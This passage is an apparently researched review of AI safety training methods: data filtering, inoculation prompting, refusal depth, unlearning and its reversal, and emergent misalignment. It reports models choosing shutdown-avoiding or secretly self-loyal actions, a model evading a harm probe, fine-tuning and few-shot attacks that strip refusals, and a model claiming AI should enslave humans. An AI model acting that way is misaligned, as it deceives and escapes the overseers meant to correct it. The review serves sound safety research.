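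One model learned from unfiltered text. A second learned from text filtered with a blocklist, which removed 9.3% of the text in the main training stage, including most discussion of AI, along with hostile fictional machines such as HAL 9000. Two more learned from unfiltered text plus invented news articles, research papers, science fiction and other documents, which made up about 1% of all tokens. These documents showed AI systems in high-stakes situations, doing what their developers would want in one model's set and misbehaving in the other's.

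The test consisted of 4,174 questions that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from material on AI safety. In each, an AI must choose between an acceptable action and a misaligned one, meaning one that goes against its developers' intentions. The misaligned action always offers some advantage, such as more resources or avoiding shutdown. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own values.

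The researchers also used the main test questions to generate the invented documents. For each of the 2,671 questions based on articles, they generated about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation makes the good choice and about as many in which it makes the bad one. A model could therefore do well on these questions by remembering what the AI did in the documents. To check for this, the researchers generated no documents from the other 1,503 questions, which were based on textbooks. The table gives the base models' results.

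| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, seeded questions (%) | Misaligned choices, held-out questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 |
| Most text about AI filtered out | 31 | 22 |
| Unfiltered, plus stories of misbehaving AI | 51 | 40 |
| Unfiltered, plus stories of well-behaved AI | 9 | 6 |

The good stories worked just as well on the held-out questions, so the model had learned more than the answers to particular questions. The bad stories had no effect on the held-out questions, so the rise from 45% to 51% may only reflect familiarity with the seeded situations. A model choosing at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so a score of 51% is better evidence of no consistent tendency than of a tendency to choose misaligned actions.

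The held-out set is also limited, because the same model wrote both sets of questions, in the same format and on similar subjects. The result shows that the effect extends to new questions, but not that it would extend to an agent doing a long task. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their models could not handle realistic tasks of that kind.

Filtering reduced misaligned choices, contrary to what Maini and colleagues found for harmful requests, but the added stories reduced them much more. Combining the two worked about as well as the stories alone. These results fit the case for exposure, because many of the good stories describe an AI that considers the bad action before rejecting it. The filtered training data contained few examples of AI systems in such situations.

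All four models then went through the same supervised training and DPO. With a system prompt telling the model to be helpful, harmless and honest, the unfiltered model still made misaligned choices 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model that had learned from good stories. More relevant safety examples in post-training might have narrowed the gap, since the ones used mostly concerned dangerous requests and toxic language, whereas the test was about deception and seeking power.

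The model trained on stories of misbehaving AI also ended up less misaligned than the unfiltered one, with or without the system prompt. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure made the bad behaviour easier for post-training to target, as in the 4chan experiments. However, some models trained on the bad stories only near the end of pretraining remained more misaligned after post-training. Exposure can evidently help or harm depending on when it happens, and nobody has a good explanation yet.

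Developers could apply the method to a model that has already been pretrained. When the researchers trained a finished base model on another billion tokens, half of them good stories, it made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on such stories throughout. This is a considerable practical advantage over filtering, because thoroughly correcting a filter's mistakes means repeating pretraining.

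Training on the good stories lowered the average score on seven capability benchmarks by 2 to 4 percentage points, depending on when the researchers added them. Some losses were much larger. The model trained on the stories throughout fell from 85% to 74% on ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, and from 66% to 55% on PIQA, which tests common sense about physical objects. Adding the stories late avoided the loss on ARC Easy but lowered the MMLU score from 53% to 47%. Each figure comes from one training run, so part of the change may be chance, but a company would want to explain an 11-point drop before adopting the method.

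### Asking for bad behaviour during training

Tice and colleagues report that good stories failed to reduce emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on one bad habit makes a model behave badly in general. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may start expressing hostility to humans. One remedy is inoculation prompting. During fine-tuning, developers add an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour in the examples, and they leave the instruction out when people use the model. The model can then learn the behaviour as a response to the instruction rather than as a general habit.

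Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, illustrate the method with two harmless habits. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and it learned to use both everywhere. When every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered other questions in English, though often still in capitals.

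The likely explanation follows from the training loss, which for a reply y to a prompt x becomes

loss = −log p(y | instruction, x)

Suppose a model is trained on replies written in Spanish and in capital letters. It would normally begin a reply in Spanish with a probability of 1%, but an instruction to speak Spanish raises this to 95%. The loss on that choice falls from 4.6 to 0.05. Training raises the model's score for Spanish in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability of Spanish, and the instruction reduces 1 − p from 0.99 to 0.05. The model therefore learns little about speaking Spanish. It still learns to use capital letters, because the instruction doesn't mention them and they remain improbable.

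Further experiments support this account. Instructions that did not describe the unwanted behaviour failed to prevent it. In one experiment, a model learned to associate the name Bob with Spanish. Telling it "You are Bob" during later training worked much like asking for Spanish directly, although a similar link between the name Alice and capital letters had a weaker effect.

In experiments on emergent misalignment, training with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" almost completely prevented the general bad behaviour on three datasets. The models still learned the narrow habit, such as writing insecure code, and kept it after the instruction was removed. Developers therefore need to describe what they want to prevent, which is difficult if they have not noticed it in the data.

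Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on flattery and abuse in a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*. They fine-tuned a small model on mathematics examples in which the user proposed a correct answer and the reply praised and confirmed it. The model learned to confirm wrong answers too. Stating in each training prompt that the user was correct usually reduced this, with a small loss of accuracy on the trained task.

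In another experiment, researchers trained a model on 24,000 persuasive but toxic replies from an online debating forum. Four of the five training instructions they tried, such as one asking for a very mean and disrespectful reply, made the model less abusive than a safety instruction given only when the model was in use. An automatic judge also rated its replies slightly more persuasive, so in this case the model learned a useful skill from abusive text without learning as much of the abuse.

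The method depends heavily on wording. In the flattery experiment, telling the model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct worked well, but telling it to "respond" that way worked much less well. Wichers and colleagues suggest choosing the instructions that most strongly produce the bad behaviour before training, since these generally prevented it best, with correlations ranging from 0.57 to 0.90.

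This advice is harder to follow with a model that has already had refusal training. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that such instructions often failed to produce the unwanted behaviour, possibly because the model refused. The researchers had to try ten rewordings before settling on one that asked the model to play a wicked adviser. In one test by Wichers and colleagues, adding the instruction to harmless data made the model worse at following instructions. Both 2025 papers tested the method only with supervised fine-tuning, although Tan and colleagues cite a study that found a similar technique useful in reinforcement learning.

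### The filterers' reply

Supporters of filtering can reply that a model that recognises harmful text can also produce it. Conditional pretraining teaches the model what follows a bad label as well as a good one, and someone who controls the prompt can ask for either. The protection often depends on a procedure that the developer runs while the model is in use, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can switch that procedure off. Without the search for the warning token, Maini and colleagues' model answered 23.0% of harmful requests after the mathematics training, instead of 8.3%. Someone who obtained the 4chan model and left out the steering would also have a more toxic model than if Li and colleagues had used only clean text.

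Inoculation also leaves the model able to produce the behaviour. Tan and colleagues could bring it back fairly easily with other system prompts. With insecure code, even the instruction "You write secure code" produced some misaligned answers. They say this distinguishes inoculation from unlearning.

This objection is more serious for some harms than for others. A bully gains little from a model that can write insults, because he can write them himself. The main concern there is abuse that nobody asked for, and recognising abuse helps to prevent it. With instructions for making a nerve agent, a single successful request can be enough to cause the harm. A rewritten lesson about lynching should keep the history, but rewriting a procedure for making a poison doesn't help if the facts remain, because the procedure is just as usable with a warning in front of it. For scientific knowledge of this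 kind, O'Brien and colleagues' results make the case for filtering stronger than the case for keeping the text in.

Tice and colleagues accept that some text should still be removed. Detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, for example, could help a model work out when someone is watching it. They suggest adding good examples, putting accounts of bad behaviour in context, and filtering selected harmful material. A developer who followed this advice would need more than a harmfulness rating to decide how to treat each document. A racist rant and a recipe for poison might get the same rating, but a model may need to recognise the rant, while it doesn't need to know the recipe.

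## Whether later training deletes a learned pattern or hides it

Refusal training, unlearning and circuit breaking all start with a model that has already learned harmful patterns. Deleting those patterns would give much the same protection as filtering at much lower cost. But if these methods only make the patterns less likely to appear, the protection may fail when someone retrains the model or finds a prompt that elicits them. The mathematics of preference training gives a reason to expect that later training hides the patterns, and most experiments since 2023 support this.

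### The ideal result of preference training

With the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, RLHF tries to maximise, for a prompt x,

average reward − β × KL(p ‖ p₀)

As in the DPO formula, p and p₀ are the probabilities that the trained model and the starting model give to a reply, and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far two sets of probabilities differ. It is the average of log(p/p₀) over replies drawn from p, and it is zero when the two models agree. The best possible solution is

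p\*(y | x) = p₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where y is a reply, r(x, y) is its reward, p\* is the ideal probability, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. DPO aims at the same solution.

Training therefore multiplies each reply's old probability by a factor that depends on its reward. That factor is never zero for a finite reward, so any reply the starting model could give remains possible. Suppose the starting model gives a harmful reply with a probability of 0.2 and a safe one with a probability of 0.8, the safe reply's reward is 5 higher, and the penalty weight β is 1. The odds of the harmful reply fall from 0.25 to 0.25 × e⁻⁵ ≈ 0.0017, which is a probability of about 0.17%. Someone who asked a thousand times would still have about an 81% chance of getting the harmful reply at least once. If β were 0.5, the probability of the harmful reply would fall to about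 one in 88,000.

The formula also preserves the relative probability of any two replies with the same reward. If accurate instructions for making a poison were ten times as likely as inaccurate ones before this training, and the reward model gives both the same low score, the accurate ones are still ten times as likely afterwards. The ideal model gives such instructions much less often, but it retains what it had learned about which ones are accurate.

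This result describes the probabilities of replies, not the network's weights. A network might reach the same probabilities by dismantling whatever it uses to write poison recipes, or by adding a step that diverts it. Real training also covers a limited number of prompts, stops before the optimum and relies on the network to generalise. A probability above zero doesn't prove that a model knows something, since ordinary language models, including those trained on filtered text, give every token some probability. The formula also doesn't describe plain supervised fine-tuning or ORPO, which have no penalty for leaving a starting model. Researchers have to look inside the network to learn what happens to the underlying abilities.

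### Wrappers and bypasses

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied small networks whose abilities they knew exactly. In one experiment, they used software that converts a program into a network's weights to build a network that counts how often one letter occurs in a string. They then fine-tuned it to count a different letter, using strings in which the two counts always differed by a fixed number. If that number is 3, the network can get every training answer right by counting the old letter and adding 3.

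Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning usually left the original ability in place and added a small transformation, which they call a wrapper. The wrapper often occupied only a few weights or neurons, and a linear probe could still recover the original network's answer. When the researchers retrained a network on some of its original data, the old ability returned after a few steps. They found similar results in small networks trained on artificial grammars and in language models trained on simple children's stories.

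This experiment favours a wrapper because the counts differ by a fixed amount, which gives the model a shortcut. But refusal training also offers a shortcut, because a model can satisfy it by detecting that a request is harmful and beginning with an apology, without changing anything it has learned about the subject.

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, found a similar pattern in GPT-2 medium, a small language model from 2019. Each layer of the model contains a block that adds a weighted sum of fixed vectors to the activations:

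output = Σ mᵢ vᵢ, where mᵢ = f(x · kᵢ)

Here x is the list of activations entering the block, vᵢ is one of the fixed vectors, and kᵢ is a set of weights that determines when vᵢ has an effect. The output of f is close to zero when x · kᵢ is well below zero. The researchers trained a probe on online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic, then picked out the 128 vectors closest in direction to the probe, about one in 770 of the model's vectors. Some raised the probability of swear words, and others that of insults such as "idiots". Subtracting one of these vectors from the activations in the last layer reduced the average toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.305.

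Lee and colleagues then used DPO to make the model prefer harmless continuations to toxic ones. The toxicity score fell to 0.208, but the toxic vectors and all other sets of weights hardly changed. The cosine similarity between old and new weights was above 0.99 throughout, where 1 means the same direction. Many tiny changes together shifted x, which lowered x · kᵢ and so reduced the toxic vectors' effect. They conclude that DPO bypassed the toxic vectors without removing them. The training did little damage elsewhere, raising the loss on encyclopedia text by about 0.07.

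GPT-2 medium is very small by current standards, much of the toxicity was swearing, and training stopped after about 6,000 pairs of examples. Longer training on a larger model might alter more. Still, the experiment shows that a large change in behaviour can come from a very small change in the weights, so good behaviour after DPO is poor evidence that the training deleted a harmful pattern.

### Safety in the first few words

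A model can also avoid a harmful reply by changing how it begins. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their base models. Given 330 harmful instructions, the Llama chat model began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The Llama base model gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". The same opening cut the Gemma base model's rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. The base models had probably learned from human writing that people who begin by declining seldom go on to help.

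Qi and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the chat and base models at each token of harmful replies. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards, so safety training had mostly changed how a reply starts.

The reweighting formula predicts this in a simple case. Suppose every harmful reply begins with "Sure", every safe reply begins with "I", and all harmful replies have the same low reward. Replies with equal rewards keep the same probabilities relative to each other, so the ideal solution makes "Sure" less likely but doesn't change the probabilities of what follows once a reply has begun with it. Qi and colleagues add two practical reasons for this pattern. People writing sample replies don't naturally write half a dangerous answer and then change their minds. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely writes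 the harmful continuations that would be penalized.

Qi and colleagues changed the training data by adding examples that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. This extended the difference between the models further into the reply and often made the safety training more robust. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current safety training as shallow. In its own design, the model assesses the request before deciding. The difference from an untreated model is spread across the assessment, peaks near the decision and gradually disappears afterwards.

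A model's first words don't show everything it has detected, however. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that signs of harm inside a model become clearer as a harmful reply grows longer, when researchers look for them at the markers that normally open the assistant's turn. Later training can apparently hide good patterns as well as bad ones. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined models that had lost their refusals through training on harmful data. The models complied with almost every harmful request on one test, but probes could still rank a random harmful request above a random harmless one more than 97% of the time. The researchers fitted new probes to the retrained models, so the information was still present even if the original refusal mechanism had changed.

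An opening refusal is also less reliable at preventing harmful content than one might expect from Qi and colleagues' base models. One of the models that Tian and colleagues retrained had at least a 90% probability of opening with a refusal for each of 32 requests. For 22 of them, it began to refuse and then produced harmful content. A developer who wants lasting refusals therefore has to train the whole reply, not just its first words.

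### Whether models drift back towards pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that a model tends to return to what it learned in pretraining because pretraining used so much more data. They call this elasticity. Their theory treats a language model as a program for compressing text, since a model that predicts a document well can also store it in fewer bits. It considers a model that has learned from a large dataset and a small one, and then encounters a little of something else. Roughly,

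size of dataset × loss of fit to that dataset = the same amount for both datasets

The researchers compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker spring stretches further under the same force. If the pretraining text is 10,000 times as large as the safety data, a small amount of further training should damage the model's fit to the safety data about 10,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining text.

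The theory assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data. It also treats the datasets as if the model had learned them together, whereas developers do safety training last, so the exact ratio is unlikely to hold for real models. The experiments are more informative about those. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models and saved three successive versions of each. Training a later version on an earlier version's replies always produced a lower loss than training the earlier version on the later one's replies, though sometimes only slightly. They take this as evidence that a model returns to an earlier state more easily than it moves to a later one. But loss also depends on how predictable the replies are, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate how easily a model reverts.

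In another experiment, the researchers trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of desirable replies and then on a smaller number of undesirable ones. Models trained on a larger number of desirable replies started out better but deteriorated faster and ended up worse. The decline was steep at first and then levelled off. It was steeper in larger models (sizes ranged from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters) and in models pretrained on more data (from 2 to 3 trillion tokens).

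"Drift" is a slightly misleading word for this, because the models moved back only when researchers trained them in the opposite direction. A model that starts with better behaviour also has further to fall, which may partly explain why it fell faster, but not why it ended up worse. If the effect does grow with pretraining, adding more safety examples of the usual kind may be a poor way to make safety training last.

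### Three training methods compared in 2026

These earlier studies used models that are now old or small, and most examined one kind of training. Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared supervised training, ORPO and training with reasoning chains to see whether the choice of method changes how a model computes a refusal. They wanted refusal to depend on many components instead of a few fragile ones. They also wanted to be able to push the model towards safety without damaging its other abilities, and wanted developers to be able to correct its safety behaviour through small, local edits. None of the three methods met all these conditions.

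To find out which components affected refusal, the researchers swapped activations between runs on harmful and harmless prompts and measured how refusal changed. In the Llama model with plain supervised training, one attention head near the end of the network had a dominant effect, and it worked against refusal. In Gemma, supervised training and ORPO both produced refusals that relied on many components about equally, so safety training does not have to depend on a few parts of the network.

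After ORPO, Gemma's refusals were evenly spread, but the model also refused 31.6% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, compared with 0.4% for the base model. Adjusting a single attention head increased these refusals. Shifting the activations of whole layers reduced them from 31.2% to 20.4%, with only a slight rise in harmful replies. That reduction is useful, but the researchers wanted a small, local correction.

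Refusal and knowledge can be closely connected in a language model. When Nguyen and colleagues shifted the activations of Llama's supervised version towards refusal, its accuracy on 200 MMLU questions fell from 35.5% to 16.5%, and doubling the shift reduced it to zero. Similar changes to Gemma left accuracy between 53% and 55%. Training Gemma with reasoning chains avoided most of the over-refusal and made its safety behaviour easier to correct, but the chains add computation to every reply.

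These results weaken any general claim that later training only adds a thin wrapper or changes the first few words of a response, because different methods left clearly different traces in the same base model. The study did not test whether any method deleted harmful knowledge. Almost all the treated models already had information relevant to refusal in their earliest layers, which Nguyen and colleagues interpret as a concept of harm inherited from pretraining. The results also vary, with 18 of 256 harmless prompts changing from refusal to compliance between two supposedly identical runs. It is reasonable to expect refusal training to leave most of the underlying knowledge in place unless a relearning test shows otherwise.

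### How unlearning is supposed to work

Refusal training can succeed without deleting anything, but unlearning is meant to remove the knowledge itself. Ideally, it would be as durable as filtering, but developers could use it after pretraining. They would not have to identify every dangerous document in advance, and could respond to new dangers found in a finished model. The resulting model would be indistinguishable from one trained without the unwanted data. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) said that removal should withstand attempts to extract the knowledge, unfamiliar settings such as foreign languages, and small amounts of further training, but that existing methods often failed to achieve this.

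The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training on the forget set, so that the weights change in the direction that makes its text less likely. Developers usually combine this with ordinary training on the retain set:

loss = −L(forget) + α L(retain)

Here L is the usual next-token loss and α sets the importance of the retain set. The term −L(forget) has no lower limit, because −log p keeps growing as the probability p of a forgotten text approaches zero. Training can therefore always reduce the total loss by lowering p further. The model may stop producing the text early on, but training continues to change its weights, which can damage other abilities.

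Negative preference optimisation (NPO) reduces that pressure as the text becomes unlikely. It resembles DPO with the preferred reply left out. For a text B in the forget set, and apart from a constant factor,

loss = −log σ(−β log(p(B)/p₀(B)))

With β = 1, NPO's downward pressure on log p(B) is p(B)/(p(B) + p₀(B)). It starts at one half and falls to about one hundredth when B is a hundred times less likely than at the start. In gradient ascent, the pressure stays at 1. Developers can add a retain loss to NPO too.

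Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on activations instead of replies. At a chosen layer, it minimises

loss = ‖h(forget) − c·u‖² + α ‖h(retain) − h₀(retain)‖²

where h stands for the activations of the model being changed, h₀ for those of the original model, u for a fixed random direction and c for the size of the push. The first term drives the activations for dangerous text towards a meaningless pattern, and the other keeps the activations for ordinary text where they were. Later layers then receive noise when the model reads about the forbidden subject.

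Circuit breaking trains a model to reduce the cosine between its new activations on dangerous text and the original ones until it reaches zero, which means the two are at right angles. It does not push the new activations toward a fixed target. O'Brien and colleagues did this at six layers of their models, using small sets of added weights. The aim is to erase all information about the harmful text that a linear probe could detect.

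Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) compared RMU and NPO with DPO training that taught the model to refuse questions on the same dangerous subjects, in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. They used Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, and counted the option it gave the highest probability as its answer, so that a refusal could not hide knowledge. They also tried to read the answers from the activations in each layer. The table shows accuracy on four-option questions.

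| Treatment | Dangerous biology (%) | Dangerous biology, read from the best layer (%) | General knowledge, MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.4 | 66.2 | 58.1 |
| RMU | 29.9 | 31.8 | 57.1 |
| NPO | 29.5 | 38.6 | 52.1 |
| DPO | 27.9 | 48.2 | 49.7 |

The RMU results best support unlearning. RMU lowered the model's accuracy to near the 25% expected from guessing and made the answers hard to find in any layer, while lowering its general-knowledge score by only one point. The DPO model did just as badly on the questions, but its activations still revealed many of the answers. Unlearning had therefore changed something that ordinary refusal training had not. Unlearning may add useful protection against users who can only type prompts.

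### Does the knowledge come back?

Łucki and colleagues found that brief further training restored much of the lost accuracy under all three treatments, from about half with NPO to nearly all with RMU. RMU's low score and scrambled activations therefore did not mean that the knowledge was gone.

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) test whether a model can recover unlearned facts without being taught them again. After unlearning a whole set of facts, they train the model on some of them and test it on the others. The facts reveal nothing about one another. For example, knowing the year of one event does not help anyone guess the exact year of an unrelated event. Correct answers about the facts left out of the retraining must therefore draw on information still in the weights.

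Their definition of removal is strict. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949, a model trained on the resulting text would have had slightly different weights. After successful unlearning, nobody should be able to tell from the weights which of the two histories the model had learned. In mathematical terms, the mutual information between the weights after unlearning, U(θ), and the correct answer Y should be zero:

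I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Deeb and Roger tested gradient ascent with a retain loss, RMU and training on incorrect answers, mainly on Llama 3 8B. The facts came from dates in twentieth-century history, MMLU subjects and the WMDP questions on dangerous knowledge. The researchers compared each treated model with the original after the same further training:

recovery rate = accuracy of treated model / accuracy of original model

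For knowledge from pretraining, every method had a recovery rate of at least 88% when it preserved the model's other abilities reasonably well. This rate somewhat overstates recovery because both models' accuracies include lucky guesses. If the original model scored 70% and the treated one 62%, the recovery rate would be 89%. The treated model would have regained 82% of the original's advantage over guessing, so most of the knowledge would still have been hidden rather than removed.

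When the researchers increased the strength of RMU unlearning until accuracy on the retain set dropped to 25%, the forgotten dates still largely came back. This suggests that deletion did not fail because the method was protecting useful abilities, and that a developer could ruin a model without removing the information.

The exception was a set of invented names and birth years that Deeb and Roger had taught the models by fine-tuning. Recovery remained high after RMU but was below 35% after the other two methods. A model never trained on these facts reached 31.2% after the same further training, so those two methods may have left very little to recover. This was only one dataset, but it suggests that facts added late are easier to delete than facts learned in pretraining. Tests on newly taught fictional facts may therefore make unlearning look more durable than it would be for dangerous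 knowledge learned from the web.

Even this test cannot prove that information is gone, because a method might hide each fact separately, so that recovering some would not expose the others. The test also needs independent facts, so it does not suit a skill such as programming, where practice on one problem helps with the next. Tang and Khanna's results on deception show that a tendency can also return quickly, whereas filtered models resisted much more retraining on the removed subject.

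Deeb and Roger accept that hiding information may sometimes be enough, but point out that jailbreak tests tend to overstate how well a model hides it.

### Why deletion is difficult

The knowledge a developer wants to remove relies on many of the same mechanisms in the model as knowledge worth keeping, so a method that disrupts those mechanisms will damage both. NPO's six-point loss on MMLU may partly reflect this damage. If a method avoids the shared mechanisms, perhaps by detecting the dangerous subject and adding noise, the original knowledge remains available to anything that gets past the detector.

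Suppressing one way of expressing a fact also does not ensure that the others disappear. Pretraining data may contain the same fact in a textbook, a news report and an exam question. Lee and colleagues' examples of toxic vectors came from several layers, and each vector could contribute to an offensive reply. Deeb and Roger found that gradient ascent with a retain loss worked best when the forget set used the same multiple-choice format as the test, whereas RMU carried over better to related material in another form.

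Most unlearning objectives also specify what a model should stop producing without specifying what should replace it. Gradient ascent, for example, trains the model to make certain text less likely. That can happen because the model loses the fact, but also because it prefers another wording, produces nonsense or changes the subject. Small changes to the weights are usually the easiest to find, and they can leave the stored fact intact. One early method, which Deeb and Roger describe, trained a model to imitate what it would have written if it had never been trained on the Harry Potter books. That is a sensible target, but the developer has to estimate it, and later tests still found Harry Potter knowledge in the model.

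*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes a model that replaced a harmful answer with an odd harmless one. The researchers started with models that complied with harmful requests, including a version of Llama 3 8B without its usual refusals. They trained the models to produce activations that a harm-detecting probe would classify as harmless, and penalized them for changing their answers to ordinary requests. The training included no examples of refusals. When asked for a bomb-making tutorial, the Llama model interpreted "bomb" as a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. The answer was safe, but it was not what a person would want from a model that had understood the question.

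When the researchers kept the probe fixed, the model learned to evade it and remained harmful. Updating the probe throughout training greatly reduced harmful replies, but a newly trained probe could still detect harmfulness about as well as one trained on the original model. The researchers regard this as an advantage because developers can keep monitoring the model, which would be harder if every trace of a harmful concept were deleted.

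Distillation, which trains a new "student" network to imitate the outputs of an older "teacher", might avoid the problem of hidden knowledge. Developers already use it to make smaller models, such as Gemma-2-9B. After unlearning, a developer could use the treated model as the teacher and start the student from random weights. Because the student would never receive the teacher's weights, it would not inherit any knowledge hidden in them. It could learn about the removed subject only from the teacher's outputs.

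This gives a good reason to expect removal to last longer after distillation than after unlearning alone. Distillation would not help if the teacher's answers, or the probabilities it gave to other tokens, still contained the knowledge. Training the student could also take about as much computing power as pretraining, which would remove much of unlearning's advantage over filtering. The remaining advantage is that the developer would only need to make the teacher behave as if it had never been trained on the dangerous documents, without having to find every one of them in the original collection.

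## Why filtering removes knowledge better than tendencies

Filtering has worked much better for some patterns than for others. It made O'Brien and colleagues' models slow to relearn dangerous biology, but it left Maini and colleagues' model more willing to comply with harmful requests after later training. O'Brien and colleagues noticed the conflict and suggested that the outcome depends on whether a filter targets knowledge or a tendency.

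### Exact facts and general habits

In their account, knowledge is precise and comes from a small part of the training documents. One WMDP-Bio question asks which mutations kept appearing when H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between mammals. General familiarity with flu is not enough to answer it, and few web pages contain the answer, so a model trained without those pages has to guess.

A model doesn't need exact facts to be abusive or to go along with a harmful request. It can build an insult from words it learned in novels, court reports and sports commentary. O'Brien and colleagues therefore accept that a model may need exposure to harmful text to resist a bad tendency, as Maini's and Li's teams argued, but doubt that this applies to scientific facts.

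The difference in numbers matters because no filter catches everything. Suppose a collection has 100 million pages, of which 50 contain a particular laboratory fact and 3 million are toxic. A filter that catches 98% of both would miss one page with the fact and 60,000 toxic pages. A model may not learn the fact from one page, but it can easily learn abuse from 60,000.

The conjecture combines a claim about how widely a pattern's sources are spread with a claim about how exact the model has to be to show the pattern. Patterns that require exactness usually have more concentrated sources, but there are exceptions. The fact that bleach and ammonia produce a poisonous gas is exact, but it appears on so many labels and safety pages that it would be hard to filter out. A tendency, on the other hand, might come mainly from writing on one subject, which a filter could find.

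### Attacking models filtered for harmful text

O'Brien and colleagues tested their idea on two of Maini and colleagues' chat models, each with 1.7 billion parameters. One had learned from ordinary text and the other from text filtered for toxic and harmful content. In one attack, they fine-tuned the models for five passes over 3,900 harmful requests with compliant replies. In another, few-shot prompting, they put examples of compliance in the prompt before the real request, without changing the weights. GPT-4o then graded the replies to 250 new harmful requests on whether the model had tried to comply and how well it had succeeded.

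The filtered model and its variants with added defences resisted fine-tuning only slightly better than the unfiltered ones, and they were substantially more vulnerable to few-shot prompting. Circuit breaking worked on these models. O'Brien and colleagues also tried training the models to comply incompetently with harmful requests, but this defence mostly failed.

These results fit the conjecture, but compliance is an especially difficult tendency to filter out. Chat training uses thousands of harmless requests to teach a model to do what users ask, and no filter for harmful text would remove those. Few-shot examples show the model that it should do the same with harmful requests. The biology results are also only roughly comparable, because those models were four times as large and the filters, attacks and tests were different. O'Brien and colleagues warn against assuming that their findings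 extend to large, state-of-the-art models.

### Refusing questions about an unfamiliar subject

Filtering out dangerous science could make refusal training harder if a model needs to understand a subject before it can refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford tested this with their medical filters. They trained chat versions of their 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse common health questions in a single sentence and to answer general requests normally. They repeated the training with three random seeds and tested the models on new questions of both kinds.

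The model trained with token removal, which hides medical words completely, refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without noticeably refusing more general requests. The masked model, which could read medical words in pretraining but never learned to predict them, refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model. Document filtering did badly, because the model trained with it refused general requests almost as often as medical ones. It lagged only slightly in another version of the experiment, where the models had to refuse with a special token instead of a sentence, so its failure may depend partly on the form of the refusal.

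Rathi and Radford think a filtered model can learn to refuse fairly easily, by distinguishing tokens that appeared in its training data from tokens that did not. Toxicity is harder to recognise because the words are familiar from other contexts. Even if a filter removed every insult, the training data would still include "pig" on farming pages and "disgusting" in restaurant reviews.

They tested this account with linear probes. Probes on the filtered models could separate medical from non-medical tokens almost as well as probes on the unfiltered model, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. But probes on the filtered models did poorly at separating text about neurology from text about infectious disease, since both are simply unfamiliar to a model that has learned neither subject.

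A developer could therefore train such a model to refuse all medical questions, but would find it hard to make the model treat one branch of medicine differently from another. The model has less need to make that distinction if it has no useful answers in either branch, but it would need to judge which requests to answer if the developer later supplied the missing knowledge through a search tool.

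The experiment shows that a model with little knowledge of a subject can learn to refuse questions about it. It does not show that the model could learn which of those questions are harmful, and that is closer to what concerned Maini's and Li's teams. Rathi and Radford expect filtering to help against misalignment too, including vague character traits and tendencies learned from stories about misbehaving AI, but they did not test this. Their explanation suggests that filtering would work better on the stories, which have a recognisable subject, than on character traits.

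### A tendency with its own subject matter

Tice and colleagues found that a model trained without most discussion of AI made far fewer misaligned choices. Filtering reduced a tendency in this case, which is hard to reconcile with the view that it works only on knowledge.

Ignorance alone does not explain the result, because random choices would have raised the rate to about 50% instead of lowering it. The filtered model may have relied on what it had learned about good conduct from writing about people. Text about AI is also unusually easy to find because it has its own vocabulary, so a blocklist can catch most of it, whereas no similar list of words exists for flattery or bullying.

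This is only a partial counterexample, because adding good stories worked much better than filtering, and the result does not show how quickly the tendency would return if the model were retrained. Still, the result suggests that how widely the sources are spread matters at least as much as whether they teach knowledge or a tendency.

### How insecure code changes a model's character

Training data can change a model's conduct without containing anything that a filter for harmful text would recognise. One example is emergent misalignment, in which one trained bad habit spreads to a model's general conduct. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. According to Nature Asia's summary for journalists, the resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the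 time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to coding, while the original model gave none. Some answers claimed that AI should enslave humans.

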